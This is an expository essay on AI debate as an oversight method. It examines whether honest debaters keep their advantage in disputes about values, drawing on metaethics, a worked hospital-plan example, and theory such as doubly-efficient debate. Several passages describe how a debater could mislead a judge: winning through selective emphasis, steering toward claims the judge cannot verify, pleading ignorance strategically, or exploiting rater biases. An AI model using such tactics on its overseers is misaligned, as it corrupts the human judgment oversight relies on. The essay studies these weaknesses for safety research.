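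*Error theorists* agree with realists that moral claims are meant to be true, but think they never are. J. L. Mackie argued that moral claims could be true only if there were objective values, and that there are none. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error-theory and fictionalism*, this makes all such claims false. If Alice says the town has a duty to build the reservoir and Bob says it has a duty not to, on this view both claims are false, so the judge can't choose between them by asking which one is false.

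### Disagreement without a mistake

Kölbel asks whether there can be *faultless disagreement*, in which one person believes a claim, another believes that it is not true, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks that Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse, though both know the paintings and have thought about them carefully. Kölbel uses examples about taste because the idea seems most plausible there, but he lists moral value as another candidate. He doesn't claim that every dispute about taste is faultless. A man who thinks one actress was prettier than another may have forgotten what the second one looked like, and a photograph could correct him.

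A short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible:

1. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue.
2. If Matisse is not better, Olivia believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

A realist can accept the conclusion and add that we may never find out who is wrong. A milder realist can say that both women reasoned perfectly well, although one of them has a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because it means a fully informed person can do everything right and still be misled. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* defends a similar view of morality, where "faultless" describes how people form their beliefs.

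Another response is that Olivia means only that she prefers Matisse, so Felicity isn't contradicting her. Kölbel objects that Olivia's claim is about Matisse, not about her preferences. Suppose he thinks on Monday that Matisse is better, then looks at more paintings and changes his mind by Wednesday. He can now say that Monday's belief about Matisse was false, although it was true on Monday that he preferred Matisse. He also thinks that expressivists can't avoid the argument by not using the word "true". If they allow that Olivia and Felicity really disagree, the argument works just as well with the rule that it is a mistake to judge Matisse better if he is not.

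Kölbel replaces the third step with the rule that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from one's own perspective. Olivia and Felicity can then contradict each other without either making a mistake. On some subjects, such as how many chairs are in a room, the rules for forming beliefs do not allow perspectives to differ in this way.

He also agrees with the philosopher Huw Price that people usually argue because they assume one side must be wrong. Arguing then lets them share what they know and catch each other's errors. AI debate relies on the same assumption. Even when a disagreement is faultless, the judge names a winner, perhaps because that side's answer is true from her perspective. Training then pushes the losing system away from an answer that was not a mistake.

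### Why realism does not give the judge something to check

Of these positions, realism about objective moral facts makes value disputes most like disputes about prime numbers, because the correct answer does not depend on the judge. But as in the coin-flip game, a correct answer is not enough. The debate must also end in a statement small enough for the judge to verify unaided.

Realism does not guarantee that anyone can find out the moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if those facts do not depend on what people think, everyone could be wrong about them. The judge in a debate could therefore be wrong too. Irving and Askell make a similar point about training in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, where they take no position on whether some actions are objectively good but say that this kind of goodness is "not yet available as a target for AI training".

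Some critics of realism argue that our upbringing, culture and experience would have given us the same moral beliefs whatever the moral facts were. If they are right, the judge's verdict is no evidence about those facts. Some realists reply that moral facts do affect what happens. They argue, for example, that Hitler would not have acted as he did if he had not been depraved.

Other realists try to identify moral facts with something people can observe. If goodness were pleasure, for example, measuring pleasure could settle a dispute about what is good. G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that we can always sensibly ask whether a pleasant thing is good. Later philosophers replied that we can also sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. Critics doubt that the comparison works for moral terms. In a debate, Bob could accept Alice's measurements of pleasure and still deny that they show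 what is good, and the judge would first have to decide whether goodness is pleasure.

### Three meanings of honesty

A typical liar says something false, does not believe it, and misleads the listener. These do not always occur together, so "honesty" can mean at least three different things.

Honesty can mean *saying what is true*, as Buhl and colleagues use the word. If Alice trusts an old map and says the reservoir will flood 20 houses when it will flood 40, she is not honest in this sense, even though she believes what she says.

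Honesty can mean *sincerity*, or saying what one believes. Suppose Alice thinks the number is 40 but says 20 because it helps her case. If a new survey then finds that 20 is correct, her statement was true but not sincere.

It can also mean *not misleading*. Alice says that nobody from the valley objected at the public hearing. This is true and she believes it, but the residents only learned about the hearing a week after it took place. If the judge concludes that the residents are willing to move, Alice has misled her.

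The central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, depends on the first meaning. Bob can use a newer map to refute "20 houses" equally well whether Alice was lying or mistaken. Michael and colleagues note that the original proposal told judges to vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie. Together with the central claim, this rule implies that the best debaters would never lie. But a judge can't see what a debater believes, so she can only catch false statements.

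Carro and colleagues think that this leaves out the speaker's beliefs, which are important because lying requires believing that the claim is false. A debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer might defend it as effectively as the opponent defends the right one, which would undermine the central claim. This is not a serious problem when the judge has something to check. However firmly Alice believes that 9 is prime, the judge can divide it by 3. It matters more in a remaining value disagreement, where neither side may be saying anything that the judge can show to be false. One side may then be more honest only because it is more sincere, and Carro and colleagues tested whether sincerity makes AI debaters more persuasive.

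The third meaning matters even when every statement is true. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters could not lie about a pixel but could choose pixels that would fool the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behavior once the opponent has exposed it, even if the original question goes unanswered. Misleading behavior need not be deliberate. Irving and Askell point out that an AI system trained on human answers might have no concept of truth beyond what people say is the best answer.

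Alice's remark about the hearing gave the judge a false factual belief, which Bob can correct by showing when the residents learned of the hearing. Honesty could therefore keep an advantage in a dispute about values whenever the dishonest side relies on such beliefs. But Alice might spend most of her time on the families who will get clean water and mention the 40 houses only briefly. The judge could then come to care more about the water without believing anything false, and Bob would have no error to point to.

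## The argument that persuasiveness decides evaluative debates

If debaters can win disputes about values through emphasis alone, as Alice might in the reservoir debate, honesty loses the protection it had in the debate about primes. The worry amounts to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Honesty wins debates because an opponent can narrow a falsehood to a checkable endpoint, a statement small enough for the judge to verify unaided.
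2. Some disputes continue after both sides agree on every relevant fact.
3. In those disputes neither side has to say anything false, so the opponent has nothing to narrow down.
4. The game still names a winner.
5. So the winner is whichever side is better at persuading the judge.

Much of this argument is older than AI debate. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin (2005; first published 1985) asked what makes it possible for people to argue. In his example, a man says he is taking a certain road so that he can pick up the fish last. His companion tells him to leave the supermarket until last instead, so that the ice cream won't melt. He says the traffic that way is horrible at this hour, and she answers that it's Saturday. Any of these replies could end the argument, because both people know the local roads and both want fresh fish and frozen ice cream. Fogelin calls an exchange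 like this *normal* because the people in it share many beliefs and preferences and agree on how to settle their disagreements, as baseball fans do when they look up a player's record.

A *deep disagreement* comes from a clash between underlying principles. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate can agree about when the heartbeat begins and when the fetus could survive outside the womb. They can even agree that human life is sacred, but still disagree about whether the fetus has the moral status of a person. Fogelin describes such disputes as "immune to appeals to facts", though both sides may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous. He concludes that no rational procedure can resolve them, and quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "At the end of reasons comes persuasion". Henderson (2020) calls this conclusion pessimistic, and notes that some philosophers who accept it think emphasizing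 the exchange of reasons can be misplaced or even dangerous.

Fogelin's disputants can leave their disagreement unresolved, but in AI debate a judge has to choose a winner, and training then reinforces whatever won.

### Two plans for a waiting list

Suppose a hospital can afford one of two plans for shortening its waiting list. Plan A cuts every patient's wait by 10 days. Plan B cuts it by 30 days for the worst-off fifth of patients and by 4 days for everyone else. Alice defends plan A and Bob defends plan B. They agree on these figures, on which patients are worst off, and on every other effect of either plan.

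Alice points out that plan A saves more time, an average of 10 days per patient against 9.2. Bob replies that a day matters more to someone who is worse off. Alice asks how much more. If a day saved for a worst-off patient counts *w* times as much as a day saved for anyone else, the plans score as follows:

Plan A: (0.2 × 10 × *w*) + (0.8 × 10) = 2*w* + 8

Plan B: (0.2 × 30 × *w*) + (0.8 × 4) = 6*w* + 3.2

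| Weight on the worst-off (*w*) | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.2 | A |
| 1.2 | 10.4 | 10.4 | Neither |
| 1.5 | 11 | 12.2 | B |
| 2 | 12 | 15.2 | B |

Plan B wins if the worst-off count more than 1.2 times as much as other patients. The debate has made progress by reducing a dispute about two hospital plans to a dispute about one number. A judge who is already sure that everyone counts equally, or that the worst-off count double, can stop here, because the debate has shown her which plan follows from her view.

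A judge who has never thought about the right weight must decide whether it is above or below 1.2, and she can't look up the answer. The debate about primes ended with dividing 9 by 3, but in this debate the last step is where the debaters start persuading her. Moving her from 1.1 to 1.3 reverses the verdict, and each debater can try to move her with true statements by choosing which patients to describe and in what order. Holland and colleagues find that debaters have this freedom even in debates that end in a correct verdict.

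The debaters may not even agree that they should argue about the weight. Alice could say that a public hospital owes every patient the same improvement, which only plan A provides. The judge would then have to compare two ideas of fairness, and she could not narrow the dispute to a number.

### Other reasons why honest debaters win

The premise that honest debaters win by exposing falsehoods fits the experiments on factual questions, but honest debaters might also win for other reasons. If some of those reasons apply to value disputes, honest debaters could keep part of their advantage there.

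One possibility is that people are bad at lying. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns experimenters about "tells", such as a change in tone of voice or the extra time it takes to make up a plausible lie. In an early trial of the game in which debaters argue over a hidden picture, a judge could spoil the test by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because the honest player could describe the picture while the liar had to invent one.

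*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which a persuader, either a person or a language model, tried to talk somebody into an assigned answer. Persuaders did better with true answers than with false ones, but only through conversation and only where initial confidence was high. In one experiment, this advantage was statistically significant for human persuaders but not for language models. The paper suggests that people may simply find deliberate deception difficult. When the persuader really disagreed with the other person, and so presumably believed what they were arguing, the true answer's advantage was small and could have been due to chance.

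These conversations had only one persuader, so the results don't show what difference an opponent who could expose falsehoods would have made. Still, they make it risky to assume that truth wins arguments on its own. If part of honesty's advantage among people comes from discomfort with lying, that part might survive in a value dispute between people, but an AI system trained to win may have no such discomfort.

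### How many disputes outlast the facts

Fogelin believes that deep disagreements exist, but he adds that they aren't necessarily common. A dispute can be heated, or continue indefinitely because one person is stubborn, without being deep. If most practical disputes are largely about facts, the argument from persuasiveness is sound but applies to few of the questions people would ask an AI system.

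The hospital example supports this reply, because correcting one estimate can settle a dispute that seemed to be about fairness. Suppose Bob discovers an error, and plan B would save the other patients 5 days instead of 4. The two plans would then save the same number of days on average, so anyone who gives the worst-off even slightly more weight should choose plan B. If the true figure is 6 days, plan B saves more on average, 10.8 days against 10, and the judge has no reason to choose plan A unless she thinks the worst-off count for less than other patients or cares about something besides the days saved.

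The debaters can also look for better options, since they choose their own answers. If Bob found an affordable plan that saved the worst-off 30 days and everyone else 10, every patient would do at least as well as under either A or B, so the plan would rank at least as high as both whatever the weight.

In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2021) argues that if people are worried about an AI system taking harmful actions, the arguments they most need to evaluate have consequences they can verify. The debates need only be reliable enough to detect catastrophes, which he says should be much easier than finding the truth on every subtle question. Ngo also observes that people argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics until they began testing predictions. He hopes that letting AI debaters make predictions would help the judge see through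 confusing arguments. A prediction could show how many days plan B saves, but not whether 1.2 is the right weight.

Some disputes will therefore remain. Irving and Askell expect people to disagree about which actions are good even with all the information and time they could use. They cite Graham and colleagues, who argue that people reach different political views by giving different weights to the same basic moral considerations. The people in the hospital dispute also disagree because they weigh the same considerations differently.

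Debaters may also influence how often such disputes arise, because a debater who would lose on the facts has a reason to argue about something the judge can't check. Irving and colleagues limit this with a rule that a debater who switches arguments admits defeat, so Alice could not defend false figures and then switch to arguing about fairness once Bob had exposed them. But she could still argue about fairness from the start. Even if most disputes between people are about facts, training could produce debaters who steer towards the ones that aren't.

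### Refuting a value judgment by its consequences

The claim that value disputes contain no falsehoods is too strong. Suppose Bob says that every patient counts equally, that only the number of days saved matters, and that plan B is better. These three claims can't all be true given the agreed figures. Alice works out the average, which the judge can check as easily as whether 9 is prime.

Skilled debaters will avoid contradicting themselves, so they are more likely to look for contradictions in what the judge believes. Irving and Askell expect a good judge to check arguments for consistency as well as against the facts. Say this judge is leaning towards plan A, but last year she approved an ambulance policy that counted delays to the worst-off double. Bob reminds her of it and points out that plan B wins by 15.2 to 12 at that weight. She now has three commitments that conflict:

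- The worst-off should count double when the city assigns ambulances.
- They should count as much on a waiting list as they do for ambulances.
- Plan A is better.

To be consistent, the judge must give up at least one of these views, but consistency alone doesn't determine which. Bob wants her to drop plan A. Alice might say that waiting lists are different because a late ambulance can kill somebody and a late knee operation usually doesn't. The judge could also decide that the ambulance policy was a mistake.

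A conflict of this kind favors one side when the judge is much surer of some commitments than of others. This would probably be the case in an experiment Irving and Askell suggest, based on an earlier hiring study. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, some with white-sounding names and others with African American-sounding names, and otherwise identical résumés received different rates of response. Irving and Askell would add a few steps of debate to the decision about whether to call a candidate back. They think an argument based on the name might come across as obviously racist and persuade at least some judges not to discriminate. Although nobody knows which candidates the employers should have called, most people are sure that the name shouldn't matter, and few would abandon that principle to save a hunch about one applicant. The honest debater can also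 suggest changing the name and asking whether an objection to the candidate still sounds convincing.

Fogelin accepts that people often revise an argument after stating the principle behind it and seeing that the principle is false, but he doubts that this can resolve a deep disagreement. The claim that a fetus is a person, for example, may rest on a system of beliefs about souls, revelation and faith that support one another, so refuting a single principle would not be enough. He also discusses quotas for groups that have suffered discrimination. Opponents call quotas unfair because some people who benefit never suffered from prejudice and some who are disadvantaged never gained from it. Defenders can accept both points and reply that the prejudice was directed at people as members of a group, so neither side has contradicted itself.

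Godden is more hopeful. *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement* argues, using cases taken mainly from Wittgenstein, that reason can help resolve deep disagreements and sometimes does. But a judge in AI debate needs a rational resolution that favors the honest side, and both sides can appeal to consistency, because few people have consistent views about everything. After Bob mentions the ambulances, Alice might remind the judge that she once chose an equal cut in parking charges over a larger cut for the poorest visitors. The judge then has to decide which of her past decisions to disown, and the debaters can try to persuade her about that as well.

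Testing for consistency therefore rules out only some positions. A judge who gives the worst-off a weight of 1 and a judge who gives them a weight of 1.5 could both be consistent, yet they would choose different plans.

### Ties, admitted ignorance and doing nothing

Irving and Askell allow the judge to declare a tie. They expect ties to be common between strong debaters if true answers win debates, because both debaters would give the same true answer rather than lose by disputing it. But agreement is weak evidence that the answer is true. If both debaters can tell that the judge will end up favoring plan B, both will recommend plan B, whether or not it is better.

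Irving and colleagues also suggest letting the judge award one debater a score between −1 and 1, with the opponent receiving the opposite score. They were concerned that when only winning counts, a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble, perhaps on a misleading argument. Graded scores would also let a judge who thinks the right weight is close to 1.2 give both debaters scores near zero. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* also mentions the option of letting the judge ignore debates that seem suspicious or uninformative.

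In a talk about an experiment with reading-comprehension questions, Sam Bowman (*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*) described a judge who stays at 50–50 because a clear and cooperative debater still hasn't made a complete case. Bowman is content for many debates to end this way, as long as the judge is right about the ones that do get resolved. Researchers can check whether the judge is right about reading-comprehension questions because they have an answer key. They would have no answer key for debates about hospital plans, so they could count how many were resolved but couldn't tell how often the judge was right.

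A debater can also ask for an outcome of this kind by arguing that nobody can compare the two options. Under the rule that Irving and his co-authors proposed for Alaska and Bali, the opponent can defeat this argument only by naming an advantage of one option that isn't countered by an incomparable advantage of the other. Suppose Alice is losing and says that a large gain for a few patients can't be compared with a small gain for many. Bob points to the 20 extra days that plan B saves the worst-off. Alice points to the 6 extra days that plan A saves everyone else. If the judge finds these gains incomparable, Alice's argument succeeds. If plan B had also saved everyone else 10 days, Alice would have had no advantage to cite and Bob would have won.

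The rule works well when one option is at least as good for everybody. When each option is better for somebody, as in most serious policy disputes, the plea succeeds unless the judge compares the gains. To compare them, she has to decide how much weight to give the worst-off, which brings her back to the original dispute.

Alice also has a strong incentive to plead ignorance whenever she is behind. If a loss is worth −1 and a draw 0, even a small chance of a draw is better than a certain loss. The incentive is stronger if the judge treats a justified admission of ignorance as a win. Irving and colleagues recognize that such pleas could make debate useless. They add that developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but might not notice if a debater who should have admitted ignorance got away with a confident answer.

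For board games, Irving and colleagues describe a way to test such a claim. If Alice says that a game is too long to settle within 100 moves, the debaters play 100 moves, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay her defeat. If she survives, she has shown that the limit was too short. An inconclusive debate about the hospital is harder to interpret. It might mean that neither plan is better, that the debate needed more time, or only that Bob argued badly.

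Somebody must still decide what to do after a draw. Irving and Askell say that if a question depends on disagreements between people, an AI system can choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the decision to further human deliberation. They believe that doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. Delay may not be the best choice, but it leaves people where they would have been without a powerful AI system and gives them time to gather information before a potentially catastrophic decision. Their exception is a driver whose brakes have failed, who may not know whether to swerve left or right around an obstacle but has to pick one at once.

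The hospital has more time to decide than the driver, but doing nothing is still a poor fallback, because both plans would shorten every patient's wait. Suspending judgment is one of the responses to deep disagreement that Henderson considers, but it would leave the hospital with neither plan. The hospital could reasonably toss a coin, since either plan would be an improvement, but it would then be choosing without having judged which plan is better.

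A debate doesn't need to have a winner, and for irreversible decisions a draw followed by delay may be the right result. But the judge still has to decide when to call a draw. If Alice argues that the plans are too close to separate and Bob argues that they aren't, the more persuasive debater may win that dispute too.

### When both debaters are equally persuasive

Developers can train a debater against a copy of itself, which gives both sides the same persuasive skill. Something else then has to decide the outcome, so the conclusion that the more persuasive side wins can't be quite right.

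In game theory, a zero-sum game between two players has a *value*, the average payoff that one player gets when both play as well as possible. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* applies this idea to debate, treating the judge as part of the rules, not as a third player. The judge, the question and the two answers together determine the value. Debaters who can work it out in advance will choose their answers to get the best value they can.

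Suppose the judge starts with a weight of 1.1, so she slightly prefers plan A. The best arguments for plan A lower her weight by 0.1 and the best arguments for plan B raise it by 0.3, so she ends at 1.3 and chooses plan B. If Alice and Bob swapped sides, plan B would still win. It wins because this judge's weight is easier to raise than to lower, and another judge might choose plan A.

This makes the result less arbitrary than the original conclusion suggests. A judge might be easier to move towards plan B because there are better reasons for it, or because one person in pain is easier to imagine than a slightly shorter wait for thousands. The game could have the same value in both cases, so knowing that the value exists doesn't tell us whether to trust it.

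To assess whether debate leads to good answers, the same paper introduces a separate quantity, τ (tau), which measures how far an answer is from the truth. For a yes-or-no question, τ can be 0 for the correct answer and 1 for the wrong one. For a question about restaurants, it could be how dissatisfied the diner would be. A debate design *promotes truth* if the best play by both sides leads to answers with τ at or near zero. The debaters' payoffs do not depend on τ, so somebody has to define it from outside the game. For the two hospital plans, that person would have to decide what to measure an answer's distance from. One candidate is the verdict this judge would reach under better conditions.

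Irving and colleagues propose asking the judge for her opinion after different statements, a check that doesn't require a known answer. If each new statement swings her to the other side, even at the end, the debate isn't working. This would expose a judge who always believes the last speaker, but not one who moves steadily from 1.1 to 1.3 for a bad reason.

Stronger debaters could make the problem worse. In a comment under Ngo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people's ability to recognize good arguments can withstand only a limited intensity of search. It developed among people who were trying to persuade one another, so a system that searches much harder for persuasive arguments should be expected to break it. He was describing a single AI system that produces sentences for a person to rate, with no opponent, and he explained the problem with a simple model:

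rating = true quality + error

Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. If they have equal variance, a sentence rated 3 points above average is, on average, 1.5 points better than average, and the other 1.5 points are error. If the error has ten times the variance, a sentence rated 11 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. Choosing the highest-rated sentence still helps a little in this model. Yudkowsky thinks the real situation is worse, because a wider search is more likely to find sentences whose ratings are badly wrong. He compares it to early search engines that ranked pages by how often they contained a word such as "omelet", which worked until spammers began filling pages with the word.

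Ngo agreed. He hoped debate would let people evaluate more complex arguments than they otherwise could, and would fail only after it had helped researchers find a better method. Another commenter suggested protecting the judge by showing her one small step at a time, as in a mathematical proof, and hiding the rest. This works only if the question divides into steps she can judge reliably, and in the hospital debate the last step is the weight itself.

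An opposing debater helps the judge most when there is an error to point out. If Alice makes the judge care slightly less about the worst-off, Bob can only argue for caring more, and the result depends on how the judge responds to each of them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggests that truth's advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive, even on questions with a correct answer.

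### Whether moral argument has rules like those of Go

Irving and colleagues had compared debate to Go, where an amateur can tell who won without understanding the moves. In another comment under Ngo's post, Charlie Steiner argued that this comparison shows why debate cannot settle moral questions. Everyone knows the rules of Go and how to score it, and the players are superhuman only at searching through possible moves. Moral argument would be similar only if people could recognize good moral arguments and just needed help finding them.

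Steiner doubted this. People sometimes judge in ways they themselves would not approve of, and a powerful search for winning arguments will find those weaknesses. Developers could try to correct them first, perhaps by giving judges computer assistants. But he thought the correction would then be entirely responsible for aligning AI systems with what people want, and debate would only be a "fancy search for high-approval actions". He also noted that every move in Go is small, and no single stone can rearrange the board and make it impossible for the opponent to win. In the hospital debate, a vivid story about one patient might have a similar effect to such a move.

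Rafael Harth replied that this was an argument against using debate for moral questions. Developers could instead train debaters on physics and mathematics, and eventually ask them for a provably secure way to align AI, or make it do what people want. Steiner answered that defining "alignment" is itself a moral question. If people wrote the definition first, debaters could argue about whether a particular system met it. He wasn't sure that even this would work, since debaters might still win by arguing in a way people would consider cheating. Ngo was less interested in that use. He would rather ask debaters about possible training methods, and expected that many techniques for building safe AI exist and that debate could help find them.

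None of the three defended debate as a way to settle moral questions. Harth proposes keeping such questions out of the debate, which can work when people can answer them in advance. If the hospital's board had already set the weight at 1.5, Alice and Bob would argue only about the figures, and honesty would have its usual advantage. But the board would still have to choose the weight without the debaters' help and anticipate every value question that might come up, including whether to use a weight at all.

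Irving and colleagues also had doubts about complex moral questions, including whether arguments could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They suggested choosing a subject on which people tend to give biased answers when asked alone, and measuring how the bias changes as debates grow from one step to two or three. Hiring would be a suitable subject, because most people agree that a candidate's name shouldn't count. To run the same experiment on the two hospital plans, researchers would first have to decide which weight was biased.

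## Defining the right answer as the judge's considered judgment

One reply to the argument from persuasiveness provides a way to decide which weight in the hospital debate is biased. On this reply, "plan B is better" means "the judge would prefer plan B after full reflection", which is a claim about what one person would think and can be false.

Suppose the judge starts with a weight of 1.1 but would settle on 1.15 with full information, enough time and her known biases corrected. Plan B needs a weight above 1.2, so plan A is the right answer for her. If Bob moves her to 1.3 by describing three patients in pain, he has persuaded her of something false, even though everything he said about the patients was true.

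On this reading, the hospital debate does have a correct answer before the debaters start arguing. Alice can say that the judge would give less weight to Bob's three patients after also hearing from people whose waits plan B barely shortens, and she can then describe some of those people. She can't show what the judge would conclude after full reflection, but she can help the judge take the next step, which is a risk for any opponent who relies on the judge not thinking further.

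### Reflective equilibrium

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines the right answer as the judge's considered judgment. Irving and Askell begin with why people give wrong answers when simply asked what is better. People rely on quick intuition when slower thinking would serve them better. They lack specialist knowledge, for example about whether an injury counts as medical malpractice. Some problems, such as designing the best transit system, need more thought than anyone can give them. The right answer can also vary between communities. When one person hands money to another and trusts them to return a fair share, one community might expect at least half back and another might not.

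Irving and Askell suggest defining the right answer as the one the same person would give without these limits. She would have access to all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in recognizing and avoiding her biases. They call this *reflective equilibrium*. Philosophers usually use the term for the point at which a person's principles and her verdicts on particular cases fit together, after she has adjusted each to suit the other. The hospital judge was partway through this process when Bob reminded her of the ambulance policy and she had to decide which of her views to give up.

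Irving and Askell present debate as a way of approximating reflective equilibrium, but they doubt that this equilibrium is well defined for real people. They cite Sugden's remark that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. Moral judgment comes from a messy combination of brain areas, and reasoning plays only a limited part in it. If Sugden is right, the values left after removing a person's biases might depend on which of her reactions we count as biases, so removing them may not reveal what she really values.

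They also expect some uncertainty about values to survive reflection. They discuss one person's values, not a group's, because the problem is hard enough already. The definition therefore gives a right answer for each judge, and these answers could differ even if the judges reflect perfectly.

Even if the judge's considered judgment exists, she decides the debate with the views she has now. Irving and Askell compare two judges with the same ethical bias. The first is willing to correct her bias when someone reveals it, so a debater can win by pointing it out. The second likes hearing statements that reinforce her bias, so a debater can win by making such statements, and the debates may become more biased than she was. Both judges might reach the same verdict after full reflection, but debate moves only the first one towards it.

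### Human judgment as an oracle

Theorists can prove results about debate without saying what reflection consists of, by assuming that somebody has written it down as a procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a set of instructions, M, that would produce the right answer if anyone had time to follow them all. Some instructions are ordinary computation. Others ask for human judgment, which the proofs represent as a black box called the oracle, O. If three quarters of people would answer yes to a question, the oracle returns yes with probability 3/4.

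The correct answer to a question *x* is whatever M usually returns when it consults the oracle:

Yes, if P[M^O(*x*) = 1] > 2/3

No, if P[M^O(*x*) = 1] < 1/3

For the hospital, M might take the judge through a thousand relevant considerations and record her view after each one. Running M would take months. The aim of *doubly-efficient debate* is to reach the same result while asking people about only one step. The name refers to two savings: people answer few questions, and an honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem directly. The protocol works like this:

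1. Alice goes through M one step at a time. At each step, she states the probability that the result is yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number. Together, the two numbers fix the result of the step, with the probability that Alice stated. If either debater picks a number honestly, the other can't control the result.
3. Bob either lets the step stand or challenges Alice's probability.
4. If he challenges it, the debate stops and human raters answer that one question many times. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close to her number, and loses if it isn't.
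5. If Bob never challenges her, the result of the last step decides the debate.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Her instructions are to collect the published studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyze the rest. Alice leaves one study out and says that 3/4 of people would find a clear flaw in it. Bob thinks this estimate is wrong and stops the debate. If the share of raters who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins.

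A lie in this game is a false forecast of what people would say, so it can be checked even when the dispute is about values. In the reservoir debate, the judge could not look up whether losing 40 houses was acceptable. But if Alice says 70% of people would accept the loss and only 45% would, raters can show she is wrong.

### Stability and the guarantee

Small errors in Alice's forecasts could add up. Suppose M approves a plan only if people say yes to all 100 questions about it. The plan passes about 90% of the time if each question has a 99.9% chance of a yes, but only about 33% of the time if that chance is 98.9%. Alice could therefore turn a no into a yes by overstating every probability by one point, which Bob would find hard to prove.

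The theorem therefore includes a condition that limits how much such errors matter. M is *K-Lipschitz* if, for any other oracle O′,

|P[M^O(*x*) = 1] − P[M^O′(*x*) = 1]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any single question)

If people's answers shift by one percentage point, the final result shifts by less than K points. In the example above, K is at least 57. If M instead reported one of the 100 answers at random, K would be about 1.

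When this condition holds, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result can bring this arbitrarily close to 100%. The number of questions raters must answer depends on K and not on the length of M, so a procedure with a billion steps requires no more questions than one with a thousand. But even when K is 1, the published protocol requires asking raters the disputed question about 20 million times, because it has to detect errors of a sixth of a percentage point.

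The theorem restores honesty's advantage, but only relative to the reflection procedure M and the oracle O. If M is a poor way of reflecting, the honest debater will reliably win with a poor answer. In one version of the protocol, Alice can propose the procedure herself and justify it, but people must then judge whether each step of the justification is clearly correct. An oracle that the debaters can't influence may be a reasonable model for a question about a flaw in a study, but in a dispute about values, the debaters are trying to change the raters' answers.

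Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people answer some questions wrongly. The procedure can handle part of this problem, because it can allow for random errors. But in slides on the same research, they list as future work the danger that debaters will exploit questions that people systematically get wrong.

### What later theory changes

Li and colleagues drop the randomness, so their oracle gives each question one fixed answer, yes or no. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob can win by showing that the claim depends too heavily on a few of them. The paper measures this dependence with a number, ρ (rho), called the *fractional block sensitivity*. If Alice's argument is false and passes Bob's test, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false part at each level. Over *d* levels, his chance of catching her in one debate is at least 1 in ρ^*d*.

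Suppose 99 equally weighted considerations bear on the two hospital plans, and Alice defends the plan that most of them favor. The table shows how the difficulty grows as the split gets closer to even in an argument with three such levels.

| Considerations Alice claims | Errors needed to overturn her claim | ρ | Debates needed, roughly (ρ³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 60 |
| 52 | 3 | 17.3 | 5,200 |
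| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |

Checking the whole argument would mean checking nearly a million claims, so debate saves a lot of work when the balance is clear and much less when it is close.

The new protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, the earlier method for the same class of problems. Honesty is now the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and for every question rather than on average over many. But the paper also proves that if debaters and judges can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts, no protocol can work with substantially fewer than ρ^*d* questions. Close calls therefore take many questions under any protocol of this kind. Getting around this limit might require something like reading the code that produces human judgments, which Li and colleagues think is implausible.

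These results also assume that the debaters already know how people will answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this. In its model, the correct answer is the one a debater could defend before the judge against every possible reply. This definition resembles considered judgment because it depends on how the judge responds to the best arguments on both sides. The debaters never see the correct answer and must work out what kind of judge they have from the verdicts alone.

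Opposition can make this harder. In one example the paper constructs, the true answer survives an objection only if its defender opens with the right one of two arguments, and the right one changes unpredictably from question to question. An opponent who always objects can therefore defeat many true answers. In the worst case, opposed debaters get half the answers wrong, while two debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, however long they continue.

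The paper also considers a judge who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most *d* mistakes while learning from a perfect judge. If the judge errs in *k* rounds, their mistakes can in some cases grow in proportion to *d* times *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner eventually sees the right answers, *k* wrong answers would cause only about *k* mistakes, plus some smaller terms. If the goal is the judge's considered judgment, every verdict she would take back after reflection counts as an error. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with an unreliable judge calls for caution because even a few errors can do disproportionate damage.

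### Nearly even judgments

Suppose raters compare the two hospital plans after careful reflection, and 52% prefer plan B. To estimate a split this close to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 2,400 independent judgments:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,401

One judge can't give repeated, independent answers to the same question, because she would remember her earlier ones. The answers have to come from many people, so the oracle's random answers could represent either one person's inconsistency or a real difference between people. When raters disagree about a flaw in a study of caffeine, some of them may have missed it. When they disagree about the hospital plans, the 48% who prefer plan A may have missed nothing, so the 52% majority doesn't show that they are mistaken.

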